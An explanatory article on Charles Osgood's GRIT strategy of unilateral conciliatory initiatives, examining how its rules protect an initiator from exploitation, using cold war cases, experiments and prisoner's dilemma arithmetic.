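# Safeguards against exploitation in Osgood's strategy of unilateral initiatives

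## Osgood's strategy and the risk of being exploited

Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction (GRIT) is a strategy for reducing hostility between two sides that distrust each other too much to negotiate. The American psychologist Charles E. Osgood proposed it in his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. One side begins a planned series of small conciliatory steps, called initiatives, without waiting for an agreement, and invites the other side to respond with conciliatory steps of its own, called reciprocations. Because the initiator gives something up before receiving anything, a hostile opponent may accept the concession without reciprocating, or take it for weakness and push for more. Several of Osgood's rules are meant to prevent this.

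Osgood (1916–1991) taught psychology and communications at the University of Illinois. His best-known work was the semantic differential, a technique for measuring the connotations people attach to words. The arms control scholar Sarah Bidgood notes that he also sat on the Social Science Advisory Board of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1964 to 1971.

### The arms race as Osgood saw it

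In October 1961 Osgood spoke to Tocsin, a student peace group at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, he argued that every move in the cold war drew a matching military reaction from the other side, together with a "mirror image" of the enemy. Each side's belligerent steps confirmed the other's worst picture of it. Negotiating disarmament in that atmosphere seemed futile to him, but he had some hope that two sides so quick to copy each other might copy a peaceful move too. He suggested withdrawing from some foreign bases, or making the American early warning system work in both directions to show that the United States did not mean to strike first.

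Two decades later Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, described the habits of thought he held responsible. People process consistent judgements more easily than mixed ones, so those who think their own side good and fair come to think the opponent bad and unfair in every respect. Through this "psycho-logic", as he called it, people accept their own side sending troops to a friendly country on the enemy's border but are outraged when the enemy does the same. Anxiety makes matters worse because people under stress fall back on their most habitual responses, so they are least likely to find a new solution when they most need one.

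Osgood built GRIT by reversing what he called calculated escalation, in which one side acts without agreement, each act pushes the opponent to respond in kind, the acts come in graduated steps, and tension rises. GRIT keeps the first three features but aims to lower tension. His 1962 book, as quoted in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), calls the result "an arms race in reverse."

### Fearful and expansionist counterparts

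Whether an arms race can be reversed depends on what drives it. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis set out two opposing explanations, the spiral model and the deterrence model.

In the spiral model, hostility comes from fear. Each side arms to protect itself and assumes the other side knows this, so it takes the other side's arming in reply as evidence of aggression. Both sides then add more arms and end up less safe. The usual historical example is the approach to war in 1914. If this account is right, reassurance helps and threats do harm.

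In the deterrence model, hostility comes from ambition. One side wants to change the status quo and looks for signs that the other will not resist. If the other side concedes on a small matter, the ambitious side infers that concessions on larger matters may follow and raises its demands. In this model, conciliatory gestures therefore do harm, and firmness helps. The usual example is the appeasement of Germany in the 1930s.

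The two accounts correspond to two types of counterpart. A fearful counterpart is hostile because it expects attack, and would cooperate if reassured. An expansionist counterpart wants gains for their own sake, and takes them whenever they outweigh its losses. Osgood diagnosed the cold war as a spiral driven by fear, and GRIT is a remedy for that fear.

An initiator does not know whether its counterpart is fearful or expansionist, because both types build weapons and describe them as defensive. An expansionist counterpart also has a strong incentive to appear fearful in order to attract concessions. A government can also have both motives. Writing about the hydrogen bomb, the social psychologist Morton Deutsch described a fear of falling behind and a temptation to get ahead, and observed that together they made both superpowers less secure. Under this uncertainty, a strategy has to reassure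 a fearful counterpart while limiting what an expansionist one can take.

### The ten rules

Osgood's 1983 article contains ten rules, in three groups. The first four protect the initiator.

1. The initiator keeps enough nuclear capacity to inflict unacceptable retaliation if an opponent attacks it at that level. Osgood regarded this capacity as a base from which to take limited risks, provided that the initiator makes its purely retaliatory purpose explicit and holds only the minimum that deters.
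2. The initiator keeps enough conventional force to meet conventional aggression with an "appropriately graded" conventional response. Osgood wanted rough parity in regions of confrontation but thought the absolute level could come down. Steps should begin where tension is lowest and spread to the tenser regions later.
3. The initiator graduates the risk of its steps according to the reciprocation it has obtained. If the opponent answers adequately, the next steps can be larger. If not, the initiator continues with steps of about the same risk.
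4. The initiator varies the sphere and the place of its steps. No single part of its position then weakens very much, and the opponent does not feel steady pressure at one point.

The next three invite reciprocation.

5. The initiator designs and communicates its steps so as to emphasise a sincere intent to reduce tension. Osgood thought that threats and promises destroy each other's credibility, so a government has to signal a complete change of policy at the start and keep tight control over everything it does afterwards.
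6. The initiator announces each step publicly some time before carrying it out, and identifies it as part of a deliberate policy. A large and sudden first move could look like a loss of confidence and encourage aggression.
7. The announcement includes an explicit invitation to reciprocate in some form. It does not specify the form, because an exact specification sounds like a demand, with a threat behind it. Osgood believed that nothing conciliates an opponent as much as its own voluntary act of reciprocating.

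The last three show that the initiator is sincere.

8. The initiator carries out announced steps on schedule, whether or not the opponent has committed itself to anything in return.
9. The initiator continues for a considerable period even if no reciprocation comes. Osgood compared the effect to steady pounding on a nail.
10. The initiator makes its steps as unambiguous and as easy to verify as it can. Early steps carry little risk, which makes them a good place to begin opening things to inspection.

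Osgood presented the rules differently at different times. The Clinton St. Quarterly quotes six from the 1962 book. Four match Rules 3, 4, 5 and 9 of the 1983 list fairly closely, and a fifth combines Rules 6 and 7. The sixth, which has no equivalent in the 1983 list, is that the opponent must be unable to predict the sphere, place or time of a step before it is announced. The 1983 list includes wording on nuclear and conventional retaliation that is absent from the six. Bidgood dates a list of ten criteria to a 1980 article and notes that it puts much more emphasis than the original criteria on protecting the initiator if the other side defects. Osgood seems to have come to think that the strategy's protections needed spelling out.

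Neither the six quoted rules nor the ten mention encroachment, meaning an act by which the counterpart takes something from the initiator or shifts the status quo against it. Rule 2 comes closest, but it requires the initiator only to keep the means of a graded response, not to use them. Osgood also wrote of "aggression", while an expansionist counterpart might prefer less overt acts.

The groups of rules also conflict. Rules 8 and 9 exist because a fearful counterpart will not believe a single gesture, and withdrawing the gesture as soon as it goes unanswered would confirm the counterpart's suspicions. But under the same two rules, an expansionist counterpart can expect further concessions whatever it does. Protection against exploitation then depends entirely on how much the initiator holds back under the first four rules.

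### What one exploited step costs

The prisoner's dilemma, a game that Deutsch and other social scientists used to study arms races, quantifies the risk. Each of two players chooses to cooperate (show restraint) or defect (continue the arms race) without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, with the initiator's payoff first in each cell.

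| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Initiator defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperating can be worthwhile because each can respond in later rounds to what the other did earlier. Taking turns exploiting each other would give them an average of only 2.5 a round, less than the 3 they get by cooperating.

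Suppose the two sides begin in deadlock, with 1 point each. If the initiator takes a conciliatory step and the counterpart carries on as before, the initiator gets 0 for that round and the counterpart gets 5. Compared with the deadlock, the initiator has lost 1 point and the counterpart has gained 4.

A unilateral step is worth the one-point loss if the counterpart is fearful and reciprocates from the next round on. The initiator then gains 2 points a round over the deadlock, so a single round of mutual cooperation makes up for the loss twice over. Let *q* be the probability that the counterpart is fearful and will reciprocate, and *n* the number of rounds still to come. If the initiator goes back to defecting after one failure, its expected gain from trying is 2*nq* − 1. With ten rounds left, one step is worth taking whenever *q* is above 5 per cent.

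The initiator appears to risk very little, but the figure understates GRIT's risk for two reasons. An initiator that follows Rule 9 does not stop after one failure. The payoff table also stays the same from round to round, whereas a real counterpart that gains ground in one round may be stronger in the next. In another respect the figure overstates the risk, because the game offers only full cooperation or none, while an initiator that takes small steps exposes only part of these stakes at a time.

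### Tit-for-tat and unilateral disarmament

The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which won Axelrod's tournaments as Anatol Rapoport's entry. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against a counterpart that always defects, tit-for-tat gives up 1 point in the first round and nothing after that. An initiator that took twenty full, unreciprocated steps in a row would give up 20 points and hand the counterpart 80.

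Tit-for-tat protects against exploitation, but it can't end a conflict that is already under way. It opens with cooperation because it assumes the players have no history. If both sides are already defecting and each copies the other's last move, they will keep defecting indefinitely. The cold war was in that position when Osgood wrote, and one side had to make a conciliatory move that the other had not earned. GRIT's initial steps are noncontingent, since the initiator carries out what it has announced regardless of the response, but under Rule 3 the size of later steps is contingent. GRIT also accepts a different kind of concession in return, whereas tit-for-tat returns the same move. A cut in bomber production can answer a halt to nuclear tests, as happened between Khrushchev and Kennedy in 1963.

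Critics have more often confused GRIT with unilateral disarmament. In *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965), the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz distinguished between unilateral disarmament, unilateral initiatives and unilateral arms limitation. In unilateral disarmament, one side rapidly dismantles its entire military, or at least its nuclear arsenal, expecting the other to do the same. A strategy of unilateral initiatives is much more limited. The initiator presents its plans clearly to the enemy and publicises each step in advance, if possible in the enemy's own country. It does not raise military spending on the assumption that the enemy has immediate designs on it. It keeps each step small enough for the enemy to match, but does not demand that the enemy reciprocate. In unilateral arms limitation, a nation adopts its own system of arms control and publishes a timetable for reducing its forces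 to a fixed level. Horowitz wrote that such a nation often also states publicly what it will do if others take advantage.

Horowitz mentioned that last provision only under arms limitation. In his five components of unilateral initiatives, the initiator's only safeguard is the modest size of the steps. GRIT's first four rules protect the initiator better than the strategy Horowitz described, but none of Osgood's ten rules calls for a public statement of what will follow if the opponent cheats.

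This matters for Horowitz's criticisms, which he aimed at unilateral initiatives in general, naming Osgood only in a footnote. He accused advocates of assuming that altruism is as strong an impulse as egoism. This criticism is weak against GRIT because Osgood's initiator keeps its weapons and a selfish counterpart can still prefer 3 points to 1. Horowitz also doubted that officials under stress would respond reasonably to reasonable gestures, and he expected arms industry workers to oppose the policy for fear of losing their jobs. Osgood agreed about the officials but thought persistence could overcome their suspicion, which is an empirical question.

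Horowitz also objected, more fundamentally, that advocates of unilateral initiatives took for granted that the American and Soviet systems were converging and that Moscow would follow once Washington had begun. He thought peaceful coexistence might just as easily intensify the struggle, because the cold war was a matter of national interests. If he was right, the rivalry would remain even after the fear was removed, and the initiator would still face a counterpart with reasons to take what it could, a problem that the rules for inviting reciprocation and showing sincerity do not address.

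### A limit or a pace

If a counterpart reciprocates, the initiator has some evidence of good faith, but not proof. Bidgood cites a warning by the scholar Nicholas Wheeler that nothing in GRIT ensures that actors who proved trustworthy on small matters will remain so on larger ones, where opportunism is more tempting. An expansionist counterpart could reciprocate the small steps and wait to exploit a big one.

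A lack of response is also hard to interpret, because a frightened government may ignore a sincere offer for a long time and meanwhile look just like one that is taking advantage of the concessions. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, point out that unilateral initiatives carry no guarantee of reciprocity and usually lack agreed means of verification, and that governments have dismissed several past proposals as propaganda. They think reciprocation in the nuclear field is less likely at present, partly because the nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals.

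Under Rule 3, the initiator continues in the meantime with steps of about the same risk. Osgood called this the self-regulating feature of GRIT, and he reassured sceptics that the risk came "in small packages". But small losses can add up. If the initiator loses an amount *c* on each step and gets nothing back, it loses *kc* over *k* steps, and Osgood did not give a number for *k*. Rules 1 and 2 forbid the initiator to give away its capacity to retaliate, but it can lose a good deal of value while keeping that capacity. This leaves open whether the rules limit how much an expansionist counterpart can take, or only how fast it can take it.

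## Announcing each step in advance

Rule 6 calls for announcing steps in advance. Under this rule and those around it, the initiator follows a fixed sequence. It states a general policy, announces a particular step, invites the counterpart to reciprocate, and carries out the step on the announced date in a form the counterpart can check. Osgood meant the sequence to persuade a fearful counterpart. It may also make the initiator harder to exploit, although an expansionist counterpart learns from it when and where the next concession will come.

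### What the initiator announces

George Bunn, a former arms control negotiator, and David Holloway, a political scientist, wrote a sample announcement in *Arms Control without Treaties?* (1998), their paper on ways to cut nuclear forces while the Russian and American legislatures held up treaties. In the announcement, the initiating state says it has removed 50 warheads from missiles due to be scrapped under an unratified treaty. It says it plans to remove more later and will not hide the removals from reconnaissance satellites, and it invites its rival to take similar steps.

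The sample departs from Rule 6 in one respect. The initiator removes the first 50 warheads from its missiles before the rival hears about it, so only the later removals are announced in advance. An initiator might do this deliberately, to leave the rival no time to prepare for the first step. But Osgood feared that a sudden first move would look like a loss of confidence.

Bunn and Holloway wrote parallel announcements for tit-for-tat and for a third strategy, conditional reciprocity, in which the initiator acts only if the rival does what the initiator has specified.

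| Strategy | What the initiator announces | Warheads removed if the rival does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| GRIT | A removal of 50, plans for more, and an invitation to reciprocate | 50, then more |
| Tit-for-tat | A removal of 50 | 50 |
| Conditional reciprocity | An offer to remove 100 if the rival does the same or its equivalent | None |

GRIT conveys the most information and exposes the initiator to the largest loss. Osgood accepted this risk because he did not think words alone would convince anyone. The Harvard Crimson reported that in his 1961 talk he insisted words would be misunderstood until deeds clarified them. In the same talk, he defined an initiative as an activity that is peaceful in itself and "offers a template for equivalent activities on the other side". The initiator announces each step so that the other side knows how to interpret it, then carries it out to make the announcement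 credible.

### How notice might protect the initiator

If the initiator makes a concession without explaining it, the other side has to guess why. It may conclude that the initiator has lost its nerve, can no longer afford its forces, or is setting a trap. Announcing the step beforehand as part of a policy shows that the initiator is making the concession voluntarily.

Announcing a step does not always convince the other side that it is conciliatory. Between 1953 and 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev cut his armed forces by more than two million men. According to Bunn and Holloway, the Eisenhower administration held that economic conditions had forced the cuts and that they had little military significance in a nuclear age. It made no cooperative response. The administration was partly right, since economic factors probably played a major role. But Khrushchev had also undermined his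 message by boasting about his missiles, telling the West that communism would bury capitalism, and backing "wars of national liberation". Osgood's Rule 5 addresses this problem by requiring a government to keep tight control over everything it does after declaring the new policy, a standard few governments could meet for long.

Publicity also brings in third parties, who can see which side kept faith and which took advantage. Bunn and Holloway describe one example, a Soviet moratorium on testing anti-satellite weapons. In 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov told visiting American senators that his country would not be the first to put such weapons into space. Mikhail Gorbachev continued the moratorium in 1985 and asked the United States to reciprocate, but the Reagan administration responded with a test of its own. Congress, which controlled the budget, did accept the invitation. In 1986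 it cut off funds for a year for tests against objects in space, on condition that the Soviet Union kept refraining, and congressional restraint continued in one form or another until 1995.

This protection depends on whether onlookers can punish the counterpart for exploiting a step. Congress could stop the tests by withholding money. An expansionist counterpart with no independent legislature and no allies whose good opinion it needs loses little when the world sees it take a concession and give nothing back. Addressing a wider audience can also make a step look insincere, because it gives the counterpart more reason to suspect propaganda. In *Social theory and the de-escalation of international conflict*, the sociologist Kriesberg (1984) discussed the Soviet agreement to withdraw occupation forces from Austria in 1955. Moscow justified the withdrawal partly as peaceful coexistence, but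 it also presented Austrian neutrality as an offer to the third world and to other European countries. American leaders could easily see that as a subtle attack on their leadership.

An initiator that does what it announced also builds up a record that the counterpart can use to judge its sincerity. Suppose the counterpart thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the new policy is sincere. A sincere initiator carries out every announced step, while an insincere one carries out each step with probability *b*, independently of the others. After *k* kept promises, the odds that the initiator is sincere have grown by a factor of (1/*b*)^*k*. If *b* is one half, four kept promises raise the counterpart's estimate from 10 to 64 per cent. If the steps sacrifice so little that an insincere initiator would carry out nine in ten of them, four kept promises raise it only to about 14 per cent. Small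 steps therefore limit the initiator's losses but are also weak evidence of its intentions.

To deter exploitation, the initiator's record has to make its warnings credible as well as its promises. It will do so if the counterpart concludes that the initiator does whatever it says. But an expansionist counterpart might conclude only that the initiator keeps its promises to make concessions. Four concessions carried out on schedule show patience, but they are little evidence that the initiator would risk a fight to carry out a threat. An initiator could test this by including a warning in each announcement, as in the arms limitation plans that Horowitz described, though Osgood distrusted any mixture of threats and promises.

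### What notice gives an expansionist counterpart

If a government announces the date it will leave a base, a counterpart that wants the base can plan to occupy it then. This danger arises when the initiator vacates a position, but not when it suspends an activity such as weapons testing, which leaves nothing to occupy. Osgood's 1961 examples included steps with and without this risk. Withdrawing from foreign bases would have opened up territory on a known date, whereas making the American early warning system work in both directions would have left the Soviet Union nothing to seize.

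The initiator wants to announce a riskier step early enough for a fearful counterpart to arrange a reciprocation by the time the step takes place, but too late for an expansionist one to get ready to exploit it. It can do both only if exploiting the step takes longer to prepare than reciprocating. Often the reverse will be true, because a government may need months to agree on a concession of its own and only days to move troops to a border.

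Osgood's partial remedy was a rule in his 1962 book that the opponent must be unable to predict the sphere, place or time of a step before it is announced. The list quoted by the Clinton St. Quarterly names six spheres from which an initiator can choose: cultural, scientific, economic, political, legal and disarmament. If an initiator withdrew from its bases one after another along a frontier, the opponent could prepare for the fourth withdrawal after seeing three. An initiator that withdraws from a base, then eases a trade restriction, then offers a scientific exchange gives the opponent no such pattern, so preparations begin only with the announcement and the effective notice is no longer than *L*.

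It does not shorten *L*. It also hides less than it seems to, because most of the six spheres contain little that a counterpart could seize. A cultural exchange, for example, offers no territory to occupy. An expansionist counterpart can therefore ignore most of the possible steps and watch the few positions it wants.

A counterpart can also gain by waiting, without seizing anything. The Clinton St. Quarterly describes the deadlock Osgood wanted to break as a "two-nation waiting game", in which each side does nothing and tries to force concessions from the other. Once the initiator has declared a policy of repeated steps, the counterpart knows that more will follow, even though it cannot tell which. It therefore has no need to bargain for a concession that it may receive later without giving anything in return. Unpredictability offers some protection against a prepared seizure but none against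 waiting, which the general statement of policy makes more attractive.

### Experiments on communication

In the laboratory, researchers can hold the initiator's moves constant and vary only what it says. In *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, Betz (1991) had 40 men and 40 women play a prisoner's dilemma presented as an arms race. Each move offered six choices instead of two, which allowed partial concessions. Subjects faced a simulated player that followed either GRIT or tit-for-tat and either communicated with them or stayed silent.

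GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, and GRIT with communication drew the most of any condition. Communication also reduced deception against the GRIT player. Subjects nevertheless took advantage of the GRIT player more often than of the tit-for-tat player, and Betz concluded that GRIT might need to be modified to avoid exploitation. He also thought additional communication might reduce exploitation.

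These results support announcement as a way of winning cooperation. They are less encouraging about exploitation, because communication made one kind of bad faith rarer but GRIT remained the easier strategy to exploit. The experiment also could not distinguish fearful players from expansionist ones. Some subjects may have cooperated less with a silent simulated player simply because it confused them.

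Betz's comparison of communication with silence does not show what an announcement should contain. Two earlier studies focused on content. *Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (1981) compared notes in GRIT's form with conditional notes that offered cooperation "if you will", and *The Essential Elements of Communication in the GRIT Strategy* (1986) found only a weak effect. The conditional wording matters for exploitation because it does not commit the initiator to cooperate if the other player refuses.

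Diplomatic history provides a rough check on the laboratory findings. Bunn and Holloway report quantitative studies of relations between states in which GRIT did much better than tit-for-tat. The explanation given there is that a GRIT initiator keeps acting and asks for a response, whereas a single cooperative act without a request seems too little to overcome the inertia of the rival's bureaucracy. But in their own review of Soviet and American cases, they found that conditional reciprocity had worked best at producing reciprocal action. Officials dislike taking a first step when they cannot tell what the response will be, so governments are least likely to make the unconditional offers that Osgood favoured.

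### Kennedy's initiative of 1963

Advocates of GRIT most often cite the thaw that followed a speech by President John F. Kennedy in June 1963. The Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war the previous October. They settled it partly through an American promise to remove missiles from Turkey after the Soviet missiles left Cuba, provided that Moscow kept the promise secret. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then looked for ways to improve relations and resumed negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the talks stalled over on-site inspections.

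In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy proposed a "strategy of peace", acknowledged a kind of parity with the Soviet Union, and suggested that the United States might share responsibility for the cold war. He announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as the Soviet Union did not test there either. He also called for a treaty banning all tests or, failing that, all except those underground.

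The Soviet Union responded quickly. Five days after the speech, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly. Within ten days of the speech, negotiators had agreed to set up a hotline between the two governments. The Soviet Union also refrained from atmospheric tests and accepted the principle of a limited ban, which Bunn and Holloway call a major concession from its long-held position. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty that summer.

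The sociologist Amitai Etzioni analysed the episode as a trial of the strategy in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). He observed that the dangers critics had warned of did not occur. In passages quoted by the Clinton St. Quarterly, he described a different problem, which was that the Soviet government began to offer its own initiatives and Washington had to reciprocate or be seen to weaken the new spirit. Western hopes were higher than the administration liked, West Germany objected more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching. By autumn the exchange had begun to stall.

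In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Matthew Bunn, George Bunn's son, wrote that Etzioni had missed further initiatives under President Lyndon Johnson. After private talks, the United States and the Soviet Union froze military budgets, cut production or planned production of fissile material, and withdrew some 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops from East and West Germany. George Bunn and Holloway classify these measures as conditional reciprocity. They blame the end of the process on growing distrust, caused partly by Khrushchev's fall in October 1964 and partly by the escalation in Vietnam from 1965.

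It is uncertain whether Kennedy was following Osgood. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Matthew Bunn states that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. Bidgood found the book listed in two boxes of Kennedy's papers, with one copy recorded as a gift from a man in Ann Arbor. The book therefore reached the White House, but Kennedy may not have read it. If Bundy was right, the speech did not begin a planned series, so the case is evidence more about a public gesture than about GRIT as a whole.

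The episode is even weaker evidence about exploitation. Kennedy's halt was conditional, so if the Soviet Union had resumed atmospheric testing he could have done the same, and the United States would have lost only the tests it had skipped in the meantime. The United States also had good reason to expect a friendly answer. Kriesberg notes that Khrushchev had privately told Washington beforehand that he was interested in an agreement and wanted an initiating gesture. The break between the Soviet Union and China also gave him a motive, because adherence to a test ban put pressure on Beijing. The case therefore cannot show how the announcement rule performs against a counterpart intent on taking advantage, which would have been a much harder test.

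Etzioni's account points to a form of exploitation that Osgood's critics seem to have overlooked. By making its policy public, an initiator gives the counterpart a standard to hold it to. An expansionist counterpart could announce showy initiatives that sacrifice nothing and invite the initiator to match them with something valuable. The initiator would then have to accept a bad exchange or appear to abandon its own policy. Nothing suggests that the Soviet government was doing this in 1963, but Washington would have felt the same pressure if it had been.

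In the missile bargain of the previous autumn, by contrast, only one side's concession was public. Khrushchev announced that the Soviet missiles would leave Cuba, but the American promise to remove missiles from Turkey in return stayed secret because Washington had made secrecy a condition. Sometimes a government can reciprocate only in secret. Osgood's insistence on publicity rules out such exchanges, but the audience it creates may discourage cheating.

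### Verifying what the initiator announced

A record of kept promises is useful only if the counterpart can see that the initiator kept them. A halt to atmospheric testing suited Kennedy's purpose because other countries can detect the fallout from an explosion in the air. Underground tests were harder to monitor from outside, and disputes over on-site inspection had repeatedly blocked a complete ban. Satellites later made other kinds of restraint visible. Bunn and Holloway recount that when the Soviet Union agreed in 1968 to negotiate limits on missile defences, American satellites showed that work had stopped on a new site near Moscow that was two-thirds complete.

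*How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) contrasts cyber weapons with the forces that the United States mobilised during the Cuban missile crisis. Moscow could see those forces go on high alert, so a lower alert level was a clear sign that tension was easing. Most cyber capabilities reach full readiness without any visible mobilisation, and outsiders cannot see a government stand them down. Lowering their alert level may therefore fail to convey any intention to de-escalate. The paper makes an exception for cyber militias, which involve too many people to hide their alert status.

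If the initiator announces such a step anyway, the counterpart learns almost nothing from it. An initiator that had done nothing would look the same as one that had kept its word, so *b* equals 1 in the arithmetic above, and any number of announced steps leaves the estimate of sincerity at 10 per cent. An initiator that really had stood its weapons down would make the full concession and get no credit for it. Bad faith is also hard to detect, since the victim of a cyber attack may not know who launched it. Without a clear culprit, publicity cannot shame the counterpart into restraint. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* also warns of spoilers, third parties who want the conflict to continue and can use the uncertainty to undermine attempts to end it. If the initiator published the date of a conciliatory step, spoilers would know when to strike.

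Some of the paper's suggested remedies are gestures that make it harder for a government to rally its own public for further hostilities. A government can accept responsibility for its share of a crisis, postpone demands that the other side cannot meet, or address the other side's leaders by their proper titles. Because these gestures constrain the government, the counterpart has some reason to believe them even when it cannot inspect weapons. They also fit Osgood's call for public and unambiguous steps, unlike the paper's suggestion to respond to an attack out of public view so that the attacker can back down without embarrassment. An initiator whose main capabilities are invisible would do better to choose early steps that outsiders can observe, even if they do not involve what the counterpart fears most.

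## Carrying out steps whatever the response

Under Osgood's Rules 8 and 9, the steps continue whatever the response. He meant this to reassure a fearful counterpart, but an expansionist counterpart would also want its opponent to follow these rules.

### Why Osgood wanted persistence

A government that expects hostility looks for a hostile explanation of a friendly act. According to the Belfer Center, mistrust in 1963 distorted each side's view of the other's actions and proposals, and this was a major obstacle to pursuing their shared interests. A first step does little to overcome such mistrust, and stopping after it would look like a failed trick.

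Reassurance can take several steps to work. In the earlier calculation, the counterpart's estimated probability that the initiator was sincere was 47 per cent after three kept promises and 64 per cent after four. If the counterpart reciprocates only when it thinks the initiator is more likely than not to be sincere, it will ignore the first three steps and respond to the fourth. An initiator that gives up after three will have made three concessions without getting the response that a fourth would have brought.

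Osgood's own example was more encouraging, at least at first. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* describes two gestures from early 1961. The Soviet Union returned the crew of an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane, and Kennedy repeated that U-2 spy flights had ended. The exchange markedly changed the "editorial images" of both countries. But by the time Osgood spoke that October, East Germany had built the Berlin Wall and the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing, so one friendly exchange had evidently not been enough to bring lasting improvement.

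In a 1962 rule quoted by the Clinton St. Quarterly, Osgood also required initiatives to continue "regardless of immediate reciprocation or events of a tension-increasing nature elsewhere". Tension-increasing events are common in long rivalries, and a policy that stopped at each one would achieve little. But the rule lets a counterpart collect concessions in one region while causing trouble in another.

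### Three separate commitments

Rule 3 seems to conflict with carrying out steps whatever the response, since it ties the risk of each step to reciprocation. The 1962 wording leaves open whether the steps should shrink to nothing when no reciprocation comes, which would make it impossible to continue them. The 1983 wording rules that out by keeping the risk about the same.

The rules are consistent if the initiator is making three separate commitments.

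| Commitment | Does it depend on the response? | What the initiator exposes |
|---|---|---|
| To finish a step it has announced | No (Rule 8) | One step |
| To take further steps of about the same risk | No (Rules 3 and 9) | The sum of all the steps |
| To take larger steps | Yes (Rule 3) | More per step, but only after reciprocation |

In GRIT, only the commitment to larger steps depends on the opponent's response. Horowitz defined unilateral disarmament as independent of the opponent's actions, and by that definition GRIT is just as independent until the initiator considers a larger step. Until then, the difference between the two policies is how much is at stake.

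Finishing an announced step does the initiator little harm and gives the counterpart a reason to believe the next announcement. Most of the exposure comes from the promise to keep taking steps of the same size for "a considerable period", because Osgood didn't define how long that is. He compared GRIT to a courtship, with the two players "each keeping his eyes on the moves of the other", but an initiator following his rules can respond to continued silence only by not making its steps larger.

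Some steps also have no obvious end. Removing 50 warheads is finished when the warheads are gone, but a government that suspends nuclear testing has to keep refraining from tests, and Rule 8 sets no date when it has fulfilled its promise. The government can set one by announcing the suspension for a fixed term, after which it can resume testing without breaking its word.

### What a fixed series pays the counterpart

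The payoffs used earlier show why an unconditional series invites exploitation. While the initiator cooperates, the counterpart gets 3 points a round by reciprocating and 5 by taking advantage. Over ten steps, it earns 30 points if it always reciprocates and 50 if it always takes advantage. If its choice has no effect on the initiator's next move, it loses nothing later by taking advantage.

Against tit-for-tat, the same counterpart would get 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine by defecting throughout. That totals 14, compared with 30 for cooperating. Tit-for-tat gives it a reason to cooperate only if it cares enough about later rounds. Let *w* be the weight it gives each round relative to the one before. With these payoffs, steady cooperation is its best reply to tit-for-tat when *w* is at least two thirds. Axelrod (2000) called the prospect of later rounds the "shadow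 of the future" and held that it makes cooperation possible even among egoists. An unconditional series removes this incentive, so the counterpart does better by not reciprocating, whatever the value of *w*.

A fearful counterpart may have different payoffs. Suppose taking advantage brings it 2 points instead of 5, because it never wanted superiority, while mutual cooperation still brings 3. It defects only because it fears cooperating alone and getting 0. Repeated steps remove that fear, and it then reciprocates for its own benefit. Persistence can therefore work without a threat if the counterpart prefers mutual restraint to an advantage.

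A third kind of counterpart prefers a continued arms race even to mutual restraint, perhaps because its arms industry profits. Game theorists call this deadlock. In a review of the field, *Reciprocity in International Studies*, Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010) report that Downs and colleagues found that reciprocal strategies fail against such a counterpart, although bargaining that links several issues may succeed. More steps of the same kind would only add to the initiator's losses.

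### What the initiator learns from silence

The initiator does not know whether its counterpart is fearful or expansionist, but each unanswered step gives it some evidence. Suppose it initially puts the chance that the counterpart is expansionist at 30 per cent, and that a fearful counterpart reciprocates any given step 40 per cent of the time and an expansionist one 10 per cent. An expansionist counterpart is then 1.5 times as likely not to reciprocate (0.9 against 0.6), so each unanswered step multiplies the odds that the counterpart is expansionist by 1.5. The first such step raises the probability from 30 to about 39 per cent.

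| Unanswered steps | Chance that the counterpart is expansionist | Chance that a fearful counterpart would stay silent this long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

On these numbers, Osgood was right to continue after the first silence. That silence raises the estimated probability that the counterpart is expansionist by only nine percentage points, and an initiator that stopped there would abandon 60 per cent of fearful counterparts. If it stopped after five silences, it would abandon only 8 per cent of them, and the odds would be about three to one that the counterpart was expansionist.

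When to stop depends on what a reply would be worth. As before, let a step cost 1 point, let cooperation bring 2 points a round more than deadlock, and let it last *n* rounds once it starts. If *p* is the current chance that the counterpart is expansionist, a fearful counterpart answers the next step with probability 0.4(1 − *p*). Counting an expansionist's occasional reply as worthless, the initiator should take another step only while

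2*n* × 0.4(1 − *p*) > 1, or equivalently *p* < 1 − 1.25/*n*.

If a reply would open five rounds of cooperation, the limit is 0.75 and the initiator stops after five unanswered steps, having lost 5 points. If it would open only three rounds, the limit is 0.58 and the initiator stops after three. Further silence can only raise *p*, so no later step will be more worthwhile if the initiator continues past the limit.

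The initiator can follow both this rule and Rule 8 by finishing whatever it has announced and then announcing nothing more. Rule 9 needs amending to replace "a considerable period" with a number fixed in advance.

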